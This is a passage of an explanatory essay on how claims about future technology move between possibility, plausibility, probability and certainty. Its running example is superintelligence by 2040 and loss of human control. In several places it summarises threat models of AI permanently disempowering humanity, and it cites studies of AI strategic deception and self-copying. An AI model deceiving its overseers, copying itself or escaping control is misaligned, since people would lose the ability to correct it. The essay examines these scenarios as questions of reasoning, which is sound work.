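# Possibility, plausibility, probability and certainty in arguments about speculative technology

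## Four strengths of claim about a future technology

People have long argued about whether technologies that don't exist yet can be built, how soon, and what would follow. They can claim that something is possible, that it is plausible, that it has some probability, or that it is certain. These four strengths of claim are levels of confidence, and each needs a different kind of evidence. An argument can start at one level and end at another without anyone noticing. Most current examples come from the debate over risk from artificial intelligence (AI).

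Take the claim "by 2040 superintelligence will be built, and people will lose control of it". Superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. The claim can appear as any of these:

1. It is possible that people build superintelligence by 2040 and lose control of it. (Nothing now known rules it out.)
2. It is plausible that they do. (Someone has a credible account of how it would come about, though without a number.)
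3. There is a 10% chance that they do.
4. They will.

The original wording uses "will" twice and so expresses certainty, though someone who says it in casual conversation may mean something much weaker. The list is only roughly in order of strength. Anyone who accepts that something is certain must also accept that it is possible, but probability ranges from 0 to 1, and someone who gives a technology a one-in-a-million chance is making a weaker claim, as most people use the words, than someone who calls it plausible.

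### Two claims joined by "and"

The example combines two claims, that companies will build superintelligence by 2040 and that they will lose control of it, and a person can hold each with a different strength. Someone might think the first nearly certain and the second only possible. Another person might give the first a 5% probability but think that losing control would be almost inevitable if companies did build superintelligence.

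The half about control works as a conditional claim, one of the form "if A happens, B follows", because people can only lose control of a machine that exists. This form leaves open whether A will happen, so a person can be sure that people would lose control of superintelligence if they built it, and also sure that nobody will build it this century. A worried commenter on the LessWrong forum post *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident* ("doomers" are people who expect AI to end in catastrophe) separates the halves in this way. The commenter grants that it is reasonable to doubt that artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly a system that matches people across most intellectual work) is about four years off, but argues that anyone who accepts that date should find it more likely than not that things go very badly.

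With probabilities the rule for joining the halves is exact:

P(built and lost) = P(built) × P(lost, given built)

Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance that superintelligence will be built and a 50% chance that humans will lose control of it if it is. Another gives 50% and 20%. Both put the overall chance of losing control at 10%. But if they learned that a laboratory had built superintelligence, the first would raise that estimate to 50% and the second to 20%.

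Longer arguments have more joints. The philosopher Leonard Dung argues that AI will permanently disempower humanity by 2100, and Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, set out his four premises: people can build systems capable of it in that time; they will build them, because rival actors cannot agree to hold back; some of those systems will pursue goals their developers did not intend; and such systems will try to disempower humanity. Give each premise 80%, on the supposition that the earlier ones hold, and the conjunction gets 0.8⁴, or about 41%. So a reader can find every step likely and still think it more likely than not that the chain breaks somewhere. (Disempowerment by some other route would add to the 41%.)

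Two outcomes can each be possible without being possible together. A given patient might live to ninety or might die at fifty, but she cannot do both. Someone who claims that a scenario with two parts is possible therefore has to show that the parts are possible together, not just separately.

### What is claimed, how strongly, and on what support

A claim's terms need a fixed meaning before anyone can judge how strong the claim is. Torres's definition of superintelligence, quoted in *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), requires a system that could significantly outperform every possible human in all cognitive domains. This is much more demanding than "nearly all intellectual work", so a forecaster who uses it should give a lower probability for 2040. Definitions of "lose control" also vary. Uuk and colleagues take it to mean that developers can no longer reliably predict or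 steer a system's behaviour. Other work they review grades the loss by how much harm it does and how hard it is to stop, and the mildest grade is a nuisance. Only the most severe end of that scale is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

It is easy to cite a probability estimated for one claim as support for a different one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* surveyed experts and superforecasters (people with strong records in forecasting contests) in May and June 2026. The median expert gave a 62% probability, and the median superforecaster 70%, to an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage before the end of 2050. These are high probabilities for a grave event, but they are not probabilities of extinction or superintelligence, and they run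 to 2050 rather than 2040. Someone who cites them in support of the example is substituting a different claim.

A single number can hide the difference between how strong a claim is and how well it is supported. Suppose two people estimate the chance that the next ball drawn from an urn will be red. One has drawn 1,000 balls, putting each back, and 100 were red. The other has drawn none and knows only that every ball has one of ten colours. Both can reasonably answer 10%. If the next five balls drawn are all red, the first person's estimate rises to about 10.4% (105 reds in 1,005 draws). The second person's rises to 40% (6 in 15) if she treats her ignorance as equivalent to ten imaginary draws, one of each colour. A 10% estimate for superintelligence and loss of control by 2040 may resemble either person's, and the figure alone doesn't show which.

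The second person lacks what the economist John Maynard Keynes called "weight of argument", which is roughly how much relevant evidence a probability is based on, whichever way that evidence points. Peden (2018) keeps Keynes's phrase in preference to the more common "weight of evidence" because people also use that phrase for how far the evidence confirms a hypothesis, and lawyers use it for the balance of evidence on guilt or innocence.

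*Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the American intelligence agencies, requires analysts to report both the likelihood of an event and their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Likelihood words come from a fixed table, in which 5 to 20% is "very unlikely" or "highly improbable". Analysts may not put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence. An analyst who held the 10% view on weak evidence would have to write something like "It is very unlikely that people will build superintelligence by 2040 and lose control of it. We have low confidence in this judgment." The single sentence "we have low confidence that this is very unlikely" would be ambiguous, because it could mean either that the evidence is weak or that the event is more likely than "very unlikely" suggests.

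Climate science has a similar pair of measures. Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, separate likelihood, which is a probability, from confidence, which runs from very low to very high according to the evidence and how far experts agree on it. (In both documents "confidence" is a word for the support. A level of confidence in the sense of possible, plausible, probable or certain is a different thing, and the overlap is unfortunate.)

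In the AI debate, "plausible" can describe either how likely an outcome is or how good the evidence for it is. Uuk and colleagues examined 19 empirical studies of eight properties that could contribute to a loss of control, such as strategic deception and a system's ability to copy itself, and judged loss of control "weakly plausible". The label describes the quality of the evidence and the direction in which it points. They use "highly plausible" for good evidence of a risk, "weakly plausible" for poor evidence of it, and "speculative" for very poor evidence in either direction. Most readers will take "weakly plausible" to mean a low chance, but Uuk and colleagues state outright that it does not mean the risk is unlikely. Someone who puts loss of control at 2% and someone who puts it at 60% could both accept the verdict. It is also based on systems available up to mid-2025, so it is a judgment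 about the state of testing at that time. That state was fairly discouraging, since none of the studies gave strong grounds for expecting its results to hold in real use.

### Background knowledge, priors and the burden of proof

People judge a claim about the future against background knowledge, meaning whatever they accept as known at the time. When that knowledge changes, a claim can move from "cannot rule it out" to "ruled out" or "likely" without any change in its wording.

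Most writers treat the probability of an event that can happen only once, such as the arrival of superintelligence, as somebody's degree of belief. Climenhaga argues in *Epistemic probabilities are degrees of support, not degrees of (rational) belief* that it is instead the degree to which one statement supports another, whatever anybody believes. On his view, a person who says 10% can be wrong about what her evidence supports, even if she reports her own belief accurately. The urn problem arises on either view, because a little evidence and a lot of evidence can both support a claim to degree 0.1.

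A prior is the probability someone gives to a claim before weighing the particular evidence for it. Priors matter a lot when evidence is scarce. In an Effective Altruism Forum discussion of *The basic argument for AI safety*, a critic disputes the argument that superintelligence is just a matter of time, that no barrier in principle prevents it, and that reasonable uncertainty should therefore leave at least a 1% chance of it within five years. The critic argues that superintelligence might arrive in any of many decades, so the probability for any single decade is very small and a reasonable prior is that it will not arrive soon. Neither argument so far uses facts about present AI systems. The critic's prior is a sensible starting point for someone who knows nothing about which decade it will be, but people do know something about that, and the two sides would next have to argue about how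 much this knowledge should change the probability.

The burden of proof is the duty to supply reasons, such that a side which fails to supply them loses the point. It matters most where nobody can settle the question, because then whoever carries the burden loses. The worried LessWrong commenter remarks that the power to choose the baseline, and so to choose who must prove what, amounts to sovereignty over the debate. The same commenter nonetheless accepts the burden for the claims that AGI is a real prospect, that it is probably near and that it will probably be catastrophic, and adds that the arguments so far more than discharge it. A sceptic would dispute that last part. (A sceptic here is anyone who denies or declines to accept a claim about a future technology, and the claim may be a hopeful one. People who doubted that nanotechnology would bring universal abundance were sceptics too.)

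### From nanotechnology to AI

Philosophers first argued at length over these levels in discussing nanotechnology, the engineering of materials at the scale of atoms and molecules. In 2003 three researchers at the University of Toronto warned that the ethics of nanotechnology was lagging behind the science. Nordmann and Rip (2009) report in *Mind the gap revisited* that within six years the field had its own journal, at least ten books and more than a hundred papers and reports. They thought the ethicists had now gone too far, writing too much about devices that could read thoughts and too little about changes already under way, such as electrical stimulation deep in the brain, which helps patients with Parkinson's disease but can also alter their moods and personalities.

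Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, had already objected to arguments that begin with a merely possible technology and end with a consequence demanding attention now. His examples included immortality, molecular manufacturing, and a proposal that criminal codes should hold intelligent machines responsible for what they do. The defenders of speculation, as Nordmann and Rip report them, replied that a remote possibility can be disruptive enough to deserve thought, and that raising an irrelevant worry does less harm than being caught unprepared. Nordmann and Rip answered that attention is limited and that somebody has to decide which predictions are "sufficiently plausible to merit some reflection and action", but they gave no test for deciding this. Grunwald, in *Explorative Nanophilosophy*, took a middle position. He argued that speculation has a place in thinking about future technology, provided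 that people who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on and nobody mistakes speculation for applied ethics.

Bareis and colleagues have since applied Nordmann's complaint to AI. They read 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many that treated machine consciousness as highly likely or a mere matter of time, although it is still disputed whether machine consciousness can exist at all. Much of that criticism looks fair. But their conclusion, that these futures are "wishful worries" and not plausible paths that policymakers must put first, is itself a claim at one of the four levels. A survey showing that some authors argue badly is weak support for it, since a badly argued claim can still be true. The survey also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the debate takes place.

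Events have not settled the matter, and informed people still disagree widely. A comment under *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk, AGI timelines* cites a forecasting tournament in which experts' and superforecasters' estimates of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 ranged from about one in a million at the 5th percentile to 37% at the 95th. A single forecaster's range can also be wide. The same comment notes that Daniel Kokotajlo, of the group that wrote the fast-moving scenario *AI 2027*, put the 10th percentile of his forecast for superintelligence at 2027 and the 90th at 2195.

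People often misunderstand how strong a claim someone is making, and with a spread this wide, the mistake matters a lot. AI Impacts, a research group, published a list of arguments for existential risk from AI, and one reader complained to the group that the list did not separate "is possible" from "is likely". The reader had taken the question to be about likelihood and often answered no. Someone who took it to be about possibility could have answered yes to the same items without disagreeing with that reader.

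Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2025), in *Why They Disagree*, offer some evidence of how often speakers leave premises unstated. They used language models to extract 1,943 conclusions and the reasoning behind them from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, which has had many guests from AI. In 76% of cases, the reasoning depended on at least one premise that the speaker never stated. The models inferred these premises by assuming that speakers meant to be coherent, so the exact share is somewhat uncertain. On existential risk, optimists and pessimists disagreed mostly about forecasts and about what causes what.

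One of their pairs is the computer scientist Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, who researches AI safety. LeCun holds that the catastrophic risks are overstated and that gradual development and countermeasures can manage them. Yampolskiy holds that the problem of controlling superintelligence is effectively unsolvable in the long run, and that no one can guarantee permanent safety. They disagree about how fast capabilities will arrive and whether people could recover from a failure. But Yampolskiy's claim about guarantees is a denial of certainty, so LeCun could accept it and still think the risk is small.

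## What it takes to show that something is possible

People use the word "possible" in at least four senses, and evidence that settles one of them may not settle the others. A claim is logically possible if it contains no contradiction, and physically possible if it contradicts no law of nature. It is technically possible if people could build what it describes with means they have or can get. It is epistemically possible if it is consistent with background knowledge, so nobody can rule it out.

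Philosophers recognise other kinds too, and they disagree about these four. On the usual view, for example, physical possibility is logical consistency with the laws of nature. Gyenis (2025) argues in *Physical, Empirical, and Conditional Inductive Possibility* that some notions from the philosopher John Norton come closer to what practising physicists have in mind. The usual view is good enough for most arguments about technology, which tend to go wrong at the step after physical possibility.

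### From logic to engineering

The claim "by 2040 superintelligence will be built, and people will lose control of it" is logically possible on most readings, but a careless definition of superintelligence can make it impossible. Torres's definition requires a superintelligence to outperform every possible human in all cognitive domains. If noughts and crosses counts as a cognitive domain, nothing could meet that definition, because a careful person never loses the game. Showing that something is logically possible establishes little. The philosopher Luciano Floridi agrees that science-fiction AI is logically possible but still finds it utterly implausible.

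The claim also seems to be physically possible. No known law of nature caps intelligence at the human level or guarantees that people keep control of what they build. The 2040 date only starts to matter for technical possibility, because the builders would need enough chips, electricity, money and know-how by then. Someone who doubts that they will have the know-how in time can still accept everything up to this point.

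In a footnote, Nordmann distinguishes physical possibility, which covers whatever does not outright contradict the laws of nature, from technical possibility, which covers whatever humans can build. He complains that talk about nanotechnology often ignores the difference, and compares this to Alasdair Urquhart's complaint that people in the philosophy of mind reason about machines that exist only in the mathematical sense and forget to ask what resources such machines would need. A table with a ready reply to every possible conversation of 100 words involves no contradiction, but nobody will ever build it. Even with a vocabulary of only 1,000 words, it would need 1,000¹⁰⁰, or 10³⁰⁰, entries, and the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Turning lead into gold is a less extreme case. Physicists can do it to a few atoms in an accelerator, so the laws of nature allow it, but nobody can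 do it by the tonne.

Whatever people can build is physically possible, and whatever is physically possible is logically possible. The reverse does not hold, as the table and the gold show.

Epistemic possibility differs from the other kinds because it depends on what people know. Mathematicians have never proved Goldbach's conjecture, which says that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes, so for all anyone knows there is an exception. But if the conjecture is true, an exception would contradict arithmetic. So something can be logically impossible even though nobody can rule it out. People may also rule out a machine that they could build, if something everybody accepts as known is false.

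Something can be epistemically possible without being technically possible. For all anyone knows, the number of sun-like stars in our galaxy is even, but nobody can make it even. The philosopher Gregor Betz uses this example in *Fallacies in Scenario Reasoning* (2016) to criticise a report by the conservation organisation WWF, which described a world that runs on renewable energy by 2050 and called this achievable. The scenario was consistent with current knowledge and worked under many favourable assumptions, but WWF had not shown that any government could make those assumptions come true. Optimists about AI can make the same mistake. A story in which people build superintelligence and stay in charge of it may fit everything now known and still be beyond anyone's power to bring about.

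### Verified, falsified and unresolved

Betz has also developed a method for judging claims of epistemic possibility, mostly for climate and energy policy, where he thinks forecasters often have no good basis for probabilities. The method starts from any future that somebody can coherently describe. *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* (Betz 2016) defines verifying such a future as showing that it is consistent with background knowledge, and falsifying it as showing that it is false, given that knowledge. Falsification is the stronger result, because it rules a future out unless the background knowledge is wrong, which Betz allows it may be. A verified future may still never happen. Any future that nobody has verified or falsified is unresolved.

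The unresolved class includes futures that are consistent with what people know, though nobody has shown this, and futures that contradict something known in a way nobody has noticed yet.

Unresolved claims, which have been neither shown to be possible nor ruled out, tend to drop out of debate, partly because ordinary speech offers only "possible" and "impossible", and partly because a verified range is much easier to publish. In 2001 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) published a range for future sea level based entirely on climate simulations. Scientists knew at the time that the models left out the melting of the polar ice sheets. Higher sea levels were therefore unresolved, but a reader who took the range as the full set of possibilities would have thought them ruled out. Betz uses the term "verificationist fallacy" for inferring that something is impossible because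 nobody has shown it to be possible. Other scientists criticised the range, and later IPCC reports gave upper bounds alongside the model results.

It is just as easy to make the opposite mistake of counting everything unresolved as possible. Betz (2009), in *Varieties of Possibility*, calls the two policies modal inductivism, which counts something as possible only if somebody has shown that it is, and modal falsificationism, which counts it as possible unless somebody has shown that it isn't. Background knowledge doesn't determine which policy to adopt, so adopting either is a choice. Betz (2010), in *What's the worst case?*, argues that forecasters should avoid this choice by reporting the different types of possibility separately.

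The choice can matter as much as any rule for making decisions, a point that Betz credits to Sven Ove Hansson. Consider someone who plans a sea wall and always builds for the worst possible case. For a future with high emissions, the IPCC's fifth report put the likely rise by 2100 at 0.52 to 0.98 metres. Katzav, in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, describes a later study that drew three estimates of the maximum from the literature: 1.5, 2 and 5 metres. The planner will prepare for about one metre or for five, depending on which estimates she admits as possible, although her rule never changes. In the AI debate the same choice often passes unnoticed when one side says "there is no evidence that this can happen" and the other replies "nobody has shown that it can't". Both statements can be true of the same unresolved future. (Whether a bare possibility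 is a reason to do anything is a separate question.)

Ruling out a future takes more than refuting every version of it that people have thought of. Before the Large Hadron Collider opened, some people feared that it would create tiny black holes that would swallow the Earth. A safety group argued that no consistent physical theory allowed black holes that were both stable and able to grow in this way. Betz thinks the collider is presumably safe but sees a gap in this argument, since there might be a consistent theory that nobody has formulated. The group also had an argument that is less open to this objection. Cosmic rays have been producing collisions at least as energetic as the collider's for billions of years, on the Earth and on much denser stars, and those bodies are still there. Evidence of that kind counts against almost any way the outcome could happen, including ways nobody has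 imagined.

Nobody has falsified the claim that superintelligence and loss of control are possible by 2040, because there is no counterpart to the cosmic ray evidence. Whether anybody has verified it depends on how strict the test is.

### How much knowledge a possibility has to fit

Betz's test is very strict, because he counts a claim as possible only if it is logically consistent with everything that is known. Anyone who wants to verify that a claim is possible has to show this consistency. Climate models can't easily help, because they contain simplifications that scientists know to be false. Their outputs follow from those false assumptions, so a modelled future may not be consistent with what is known. Betz accepts this and doubts that the models can verify much.

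Joel Katzav, a philosopher of science, thinks the test is too strict to use. Even the most thorough climate study uses only part of the relevant evidence, so advice about possible futures would stall if every claim had to be checked against all of it. But he rejects the most common definition in the philosophy of language, which counts a claim as possible as long as nobody knows it is false. His example is a six-year-old who built a world in the computer game Minecraft on an offline computer. The child knows too little about hacking to rule out that the six-year-old next door hacks into that world at night, while the computer is switched off, and puts everything back before morning. There are endless stories like this, and someone who took them all seriously could never decide anything.

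Katzav's *Epistemic possibilities in climate science* (2023) proposes a definition between these extremes. A claim is possible if (1) nobody knows it to be false and (2) it is consistent with knowledge that at least roughly captures "the basic way things are" in its field, meaning the field's circumstances and its laws or mechanisms. To establish (2), one has to show that something like the known mechanisms, working in something like the known circumstances, could cause the event.

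Katzav tests the definition on a case from climate science. In the 1970s and 1980s, nobody could rule out that carbon dioxide from human activity would delay the next ice age by tens of thousands of years, but the only models that gave figures for such a delay were extremely crude. Better models, still simpler than the largest ones, later produced a delay too, and Katzav says climate scientists considered the possibility established only then. Under Betz's definition they would have had to wait longer, perhaps forever, whereas under "not ruled out" they could have accepted the crude models' figures from the start.

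Katzav and Betz also disagree about whether possibility lies in the world or only in people's knowledge of it. Katzav wants anyone who calls an event epistemically possible to have grounds for thinking that the world really has the potential to produce it. Betz argues that nobody can judge this separately from whether the event is consistent with what we know. In his view, calling an event really possible means saying that it is consistent with what we know and that we know everything there is to know about it, and nobody can claim the second. Betz seems right that we can't check real potential independently, but Katzav's demand for a mechanism is still useful in practice because other people can examine a mechanism.

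Events that fail Katzav's test without being impossible are "partial possibilities" in the mathematics he uses, which is called possibility theory. It assigns each claim a degree of possibility Π, from 0 for impossible to 1 for fully possible. These degrees don't add up the way probabilities do:

Π(A or B) = max(Π(A), Π(B))

"Superintelligence by 2040" and "no superintelligence by 2040" can both have a degree of possibility of 1, whereas their probabilities must sum to 1. If twenty climate models each show that some level of warming is fully possible, their agreement does not raise its degree of possibility. Katzav counts this as an advantage, because the models share many assumptions and may share their errors. A second measure, necessity, corresponds to certainty. It is defined as N(A) = 1 − Π(not A), where Π is the degree of possibility, so A is fully certain only when its denial is impossible.

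Partial possibility is different from low probability. A supervolcano is unlikely to erupt before 2100, but we know that such eruptions happen. Researchers do not yet know whether the collapse of tall Antarctic ice cliffs can raise the sea substantially by 2100, because the evidence is thin and conflicting. Katzav would say that some partial possibilities deserve researchers' attention, although nobody should act on them yet.

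His definition is harder to apply to AI than to climate, where well-tested physics supplies "the basic way things are". AI researchers know a great deal about how to train capable systems but much less about why the training works, and they disagree about whether their knowledge amounts to a rough grasp of the basic mechanisms. Someone who thinks it does may regard superintelligence by 2040 as a full possibility, while someone who thinks it doesn't should call it a partial one.

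### The brain as proof

The best way to show that something is possible is to point to an example of it. Many people who think machines can have general intelligence point to the human brain. The brain is a physical object that obeys the laws of nature and has general intelligence, so those laws permit a physical object with general intelligence.

This is a strong argument. Anyone who rejects it has to deny that the brain alone produces intelligence, for instance by holding that an immaterial mind contributes something. But the conclusion is about physical objects in general, and a brain is made of living cells. Extending the argument to digital computers requires the further premise that a computer can reproduce whatever in the brain makes a person intelligent. Most AI researchers accept this premise. The physicist Roger Penrose doesn't, because he thinks the brain uses physical processes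 that no computer can simulate. If he is right, the argument from the brain is sound, but digital general intelligence could still be impossible.

The existence of the brain does not establish technical possibility either. Birds proved that something heavier than air could fly, but people watched them for thousands of years before they had an aeroplane in 1903. The brain evolved over hundreds of millions of years, and we cannot learn how to build one just by having the finished product. Its existence is therefore not evidence of what will be technically possible in 2040.

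The existence of brains also doesn't show that superintelligence is possible, since the most capable brains we know of are human. It is still reasonable to argue that intelligence could go further. A brain has to fit through the birth canal and run on about 20 watts, and its nerve signals travel at roughly 100 metres per second, while signals in electronic equipment move at a large fraction of the speed of light. These are limits of biology, and it would be a strange coincidence if they had stopped evolution at the highest level of intelligence that physics allows. This argument makes superintelligence easier to believe in, but it is an inference about something nobody has observed, and it needs more support than the existence of brains provides. The brain shows even less about losing control, the second half of the running example.

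So the argument is a reply to sceptics who say that general intelligence in a physical machine is against the laws of nature, but someone can accept every step and still think that nobody will achieve it by 2040.

### Drexler and Smalley on molecular assemblers

Eric Drexler, an engineer, argued in a similar way about nanotechnology. He proposed molecular assemblers, machines that would build complex structures by positioning reactive molecules so that they bond where the designer wants. Richard Smalley, who had shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, replied in *Scientific American* in September 2001 that such machines could never work. They argued in public until December 2003, when C&EN, the American Chemical Society's magazine, printed their final exchange and summed up Smalley as denying that Drexler's assemblers were physically possible.

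Smalley had two main objections to assemblers. The first, the "fat fingers" problem, was that to control a chemical reaction, an assembler would have to manage every atom near the reaction site. This would take many tiny "fingers", and since the fingers are themselves made of atoms, there would be no room for them. The second, the "sticky fingers" problem, was that an atom would often bond to the finger carrying it and fail to come off.

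Drexler answered in an open letter on the website of the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation he had co-founded. He said he had never proposed fingers that pick up single atoms. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures in living cells that assemble proteins) do precise chemistry without such fingers, and he said his assemblers would too. According to the Foresight Institute, which was not a neutral source, Smalley then agreed that an assembler could use something like enzymes or ribosomes as tools.

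Smalley did not give up his conclusion, however. He replied that enzymes and ribosomes work in water, so a machine that relied on them could make the kinds of thing that living cells make, but not steel or a silicon crystal. (This was too sweeping about enzymes, because chemists had been running some of them in organic solvents since the 1980s.) Drexler said that his machines would work without water or enzymes, which meant that the ribosome was no longer an example of what he was proposing.

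In Betz's terms, ribosomes verify that molecular machines can build proteins inside cells. Smalley may well have falsified the assembler with fingers. But the general-purpose assembler that works in a vacuum was unresolved in 2003, though both men treated it as settled. Smalley had refuted one mechanism and concluded that no mechanism would work, the same gap Betz found in the first argument about black holes. Drexler had a design and calculations but no working device, and the natural examples he cited were too unlike his machine to verify it. More than twenty years later, nobody has built such an assembler or derived its impossibility from accepted physics.

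Drexler and Smalley were both able scientists who accepted the same physics and chemistry, but they still could not agree on whether assemblers were possible, partly because for a long time they were talking about different machines. C&EN reported that Smalley also believed speculation about the dangers of nanotechnology threatened public support for the field. That may explain why he argued so hard, but it has no bearing on whether assemblers can work.

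### Rutherford's denial

On 11 September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his time, told a meeting in Leicester that anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist then living in London, read about the speech in *The Times*. By his own account, he realised soon afterwards, while crossing a London street, that if an element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, the reaction would grow on its own. After 80 doublings, one neutron would have become about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium nucleus in December 1938, and a reactor in Chicago ran on a chain reaction in December 1942.

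Rutherford was right about the method he knew best. Physicists of the time mostly bombarded atoms with charged particles such as protons. Nuclei repel these particles, so nearly all of them miss, and the process consumes far more energy than it yields. But he was wrong to extend this conclusion to every method. Neutrons have no charge, so nuclei don't repel them, and his colleague James Chadwick had discovered them the year before.

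In 1933, Szilard did not know of any element that would sustain a nuclear chain reaction, and his first candidates were wrong. Whether such a reaction was possible remained unresolved until physicists found in 1939 that a splitting uranium nucleus releases more than one neutron. Katzav's definition would probably not have counted the reaction as a full possibility before then, because nobody could name a mechanism in any real material. A sensible test of possibility can therefore exclude something that people build within ten years.

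People who are worried or hopeful about AI like to cite Rutherford against sceptics. The case shows that a thing can be possible even when a great expert says it isn't. It doesn't show how often such experts are wrong, because people choose the story for its ending. Physicists have been right every time they said that a perpetual motion machine would not work, but people rarely tell stories about them. If ten famous denials turned out to be wrong, that is half of all comparable denials if experts made 20, but only one in 200 if they made 2,000. The ten stories are the same in both cases, so we can't use them to estimate how often experts are wrong.

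Sceptics can also pick cases after the fact. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. He was wrong, but we can infer as little from his mistake as from Rutherford's about what machines will be able to do in 2040.

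## What "plausible" adds to "possible"

The philosopher John Danaher imagines a future in which people recognise only one good, the pleasure of scratching their knees. Nothing we know strictly rules this out, but nothing supports it either. Hopster (2022), in *Future value change*, uses the example to argue that people who study how values may change should consider only "realistic possibilities", which must have some positive support as well as being consistent with background knowledge. That support can be a well-understood mechanism or a precedent. For example, Hopster counts the geological record of mass extinctions and huge rises in sea level as a reason to take radical long-term climate change very seriously.

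His requirement is close to the ordinary sense of "plausible", which is that there is a credible account of how the thing would come about. It is also close to Katzav's definition of "possible", which requires a mechanism. So one person may call a future possible and another may call it plausible even though they disagree only about the word.

Specialists have not settled on a definition either. Van der Helm (2006), in *Towards a clarification of probability, possibility and plausibility*, complained that professional futurists often use the three words interchangeably. Urueña (2019), in *Understanding "plausibility"*, still found no consensus on what "plausible" means or how to test for it. But several fields use the word fairly exactly, each in its own way, so the claim "by 2040 superintelligence will be built, and people will lose control of it" can count as plausible by one field's standard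 but not by another's.

### Futures worth preparing for

Scenario planners write several stories about the future so that a company or government can test its plans against them. Spaniol (2018), in *Defining scenario*, reviewed the field's definitions and found that scenarios should be possible and plausible, and should come in sets of meaningful alternatives. Planners often refuse to say which story in a set is the most likely. Ha-Duong (2006), in *Scenarios, probability and possible futures*, quotes the reasons Adam Kahane gave for this while at the oil company Shell. Shell's planners wrote stories that were about equally plausible, so that nobody would dismiss one out of hand. Any one detailed story had almost no chance of coming true exactly as written, and people tend to seize on numbers and ignore everything else.

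In this sense, the running example is plausible if a government would be unwise not to plan for it. It may still be much less likely than a future in which AI progress stalls, which could also be plausible.

People who receive an unranked set of scenarios tend to rank it themselves. In 2000 the IPCC published a set of scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions and called them all "equally sound". When climate scientists ran their models on the set, the top of the projected range for warming by 2100 rose from 3.5 to 5.8°C, mostly because the set included a new scenario with high emissions. The climatologist Stephen Schneider objected that without probabilities people would pick a scenario arbitrarily or treat them all as equally likely. The IPCC team replied that there was no widely accepted method for assigning probabilities a century ahead. Two other teams calculated some anyway, and their 90%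 ranges were 1.1 to 4.5°C and 1.7 to 4.9°C. Readers could not have known from the label "equally sound" that 5.8°C was an extreme case on either estimate.

The same habit is common in writing about AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large international group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes it as plausible that progress up to 2030 will slow down or level off, continue at its current rate, or speed up dramatically. The report doesn't rank these futures or assign them probabilities, so it gives no basis for concluding that each has a one-in-three chance. The running example would probably require both a loss of control and one of the two faster futures, so someone can accept that all three futures are plausible without accepting that the example is.

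*Plausibility and probability in scenario planning* (Ramírez and Selin, 2014) argues that planners should stop treating the two ideas as rivals and look for ways to combine them. That seems sensible, at least where the people who must act on the scenarios will guess at probabilities if nobody provides any.

### Feasible, usable and desirable

Nordmann and Rip wanted ethicists to check whether a technology is technically possible before worrying about it. Lucivero, Swierstra and Boenink (2011), in *Assessing Expectations*, think this check covers too little. They call an expectation plausible when a particular audience finds it credible, given that audience's background knowledge. They also point out that an expectation usually contains three claims. One of their cases is a chip for testing sperm at home. The university that developed it told the public that the chip could count the cells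 from small changes in electrical resistance (feasibility), that men would do the test themselves instead of going to a clinic (usability), and that this would spare them embarrassment and save insurers money (desirability). Any one of these claims could be wrong even if the other two were right.

For superintelligence, feasibility is whether anyone can build it by 2040. Usability includes whether companies and governments would give it real work and access to the systems it needs. Desirability is whether it would meet some need. This matters even in a frightening story, because people have to want a machine enough to pay for it. A sceptic might find the feasibility claim credible but doubt that anybody would give it that much access.

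Lucivero and colleagues add that forecasts tend to overestimate what engineers will achieve and underestimate how much morals will change. The running example may underestimate moral change, since it assumes that people in 2040 will still want the kind of control they want now. They might willingly hand decisions to machines and not regard it as a loss.

Nordmann, in *(Im)Plausibility2*, places feasibility and plausibility between what is technically possible and what is probable. Something is feasible if it is technically possible and fits the constraints of a particular world, including its infrastructure, money, laws and customs. It is plausible if people can also imagine it without much trouble, so that "if it actually came about we should not be terribly surprised". Horse-drawn buses are feasible, because cities used to run them, but they are not a plausible form of public transport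 today. Nordmann does not accept that high stakes make up for a weak case, and he calls the scenario of a black hole at the Large Hadron Collider simply implausible.

The number in his title means "squared" and refers to judgments about what would be plausible in a future world that is itself only more or less plausible. In a world where the police can read minds, it is plausible that they would arrest people before a crime, but that doesn't make such arrests a plausible part of our future. "People will lose control of superintelligence" is a judgment of this kind, because it describes a world that contains superintelligence. Nordmann doubts that experts can settle such judgments. He wants them either to discuss the imagined world openly as imaginary, without asking how likely it is, or to restate the claim as one about trends already under way. He also thinks that experts who study an option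 seriously are claiming that it is plausible, and should carry the burden of proof for that claim.

### Plausible enough for a lawsuit

American courts have to decide whether a complaint can go forward before anybody has tested its evidence. For fifty years they followed *Conley v. Gibson* (1957), which let a complaint stand unless the plaintiff could prove "no set of facts" that would support it. Taken literally, that phrase requires little more than possibility. The Supreme Court abandoned it in 2007 in *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* and explained the new standard two years later in *Ashcroft v. Iqbal*. The plaintiff now has to state facts from which a court could reasonably infer that the defendant is liable. This requires more than "a sheer possibility" that the defendant broke the law, but it is not a "probability requirement".

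Javaid Iqbal, a Pakistani Muslim detained after the attacks of 11 September 2001, claimed that the attorney general and the director of the FBI had singled out men like him because of their religion and origin. FindLaw's *Ashcroft v. Iqbal Case Summary* explains that the majority thought the facts he alleged did not plausibly suggest this. The facts were consistent with discrimination, but they fitted an innocent explanation at least as well. Arab Muslim men had carried out the attacks, so an honest investigation could also have led to the detention of thousands of Arab Muslim men.

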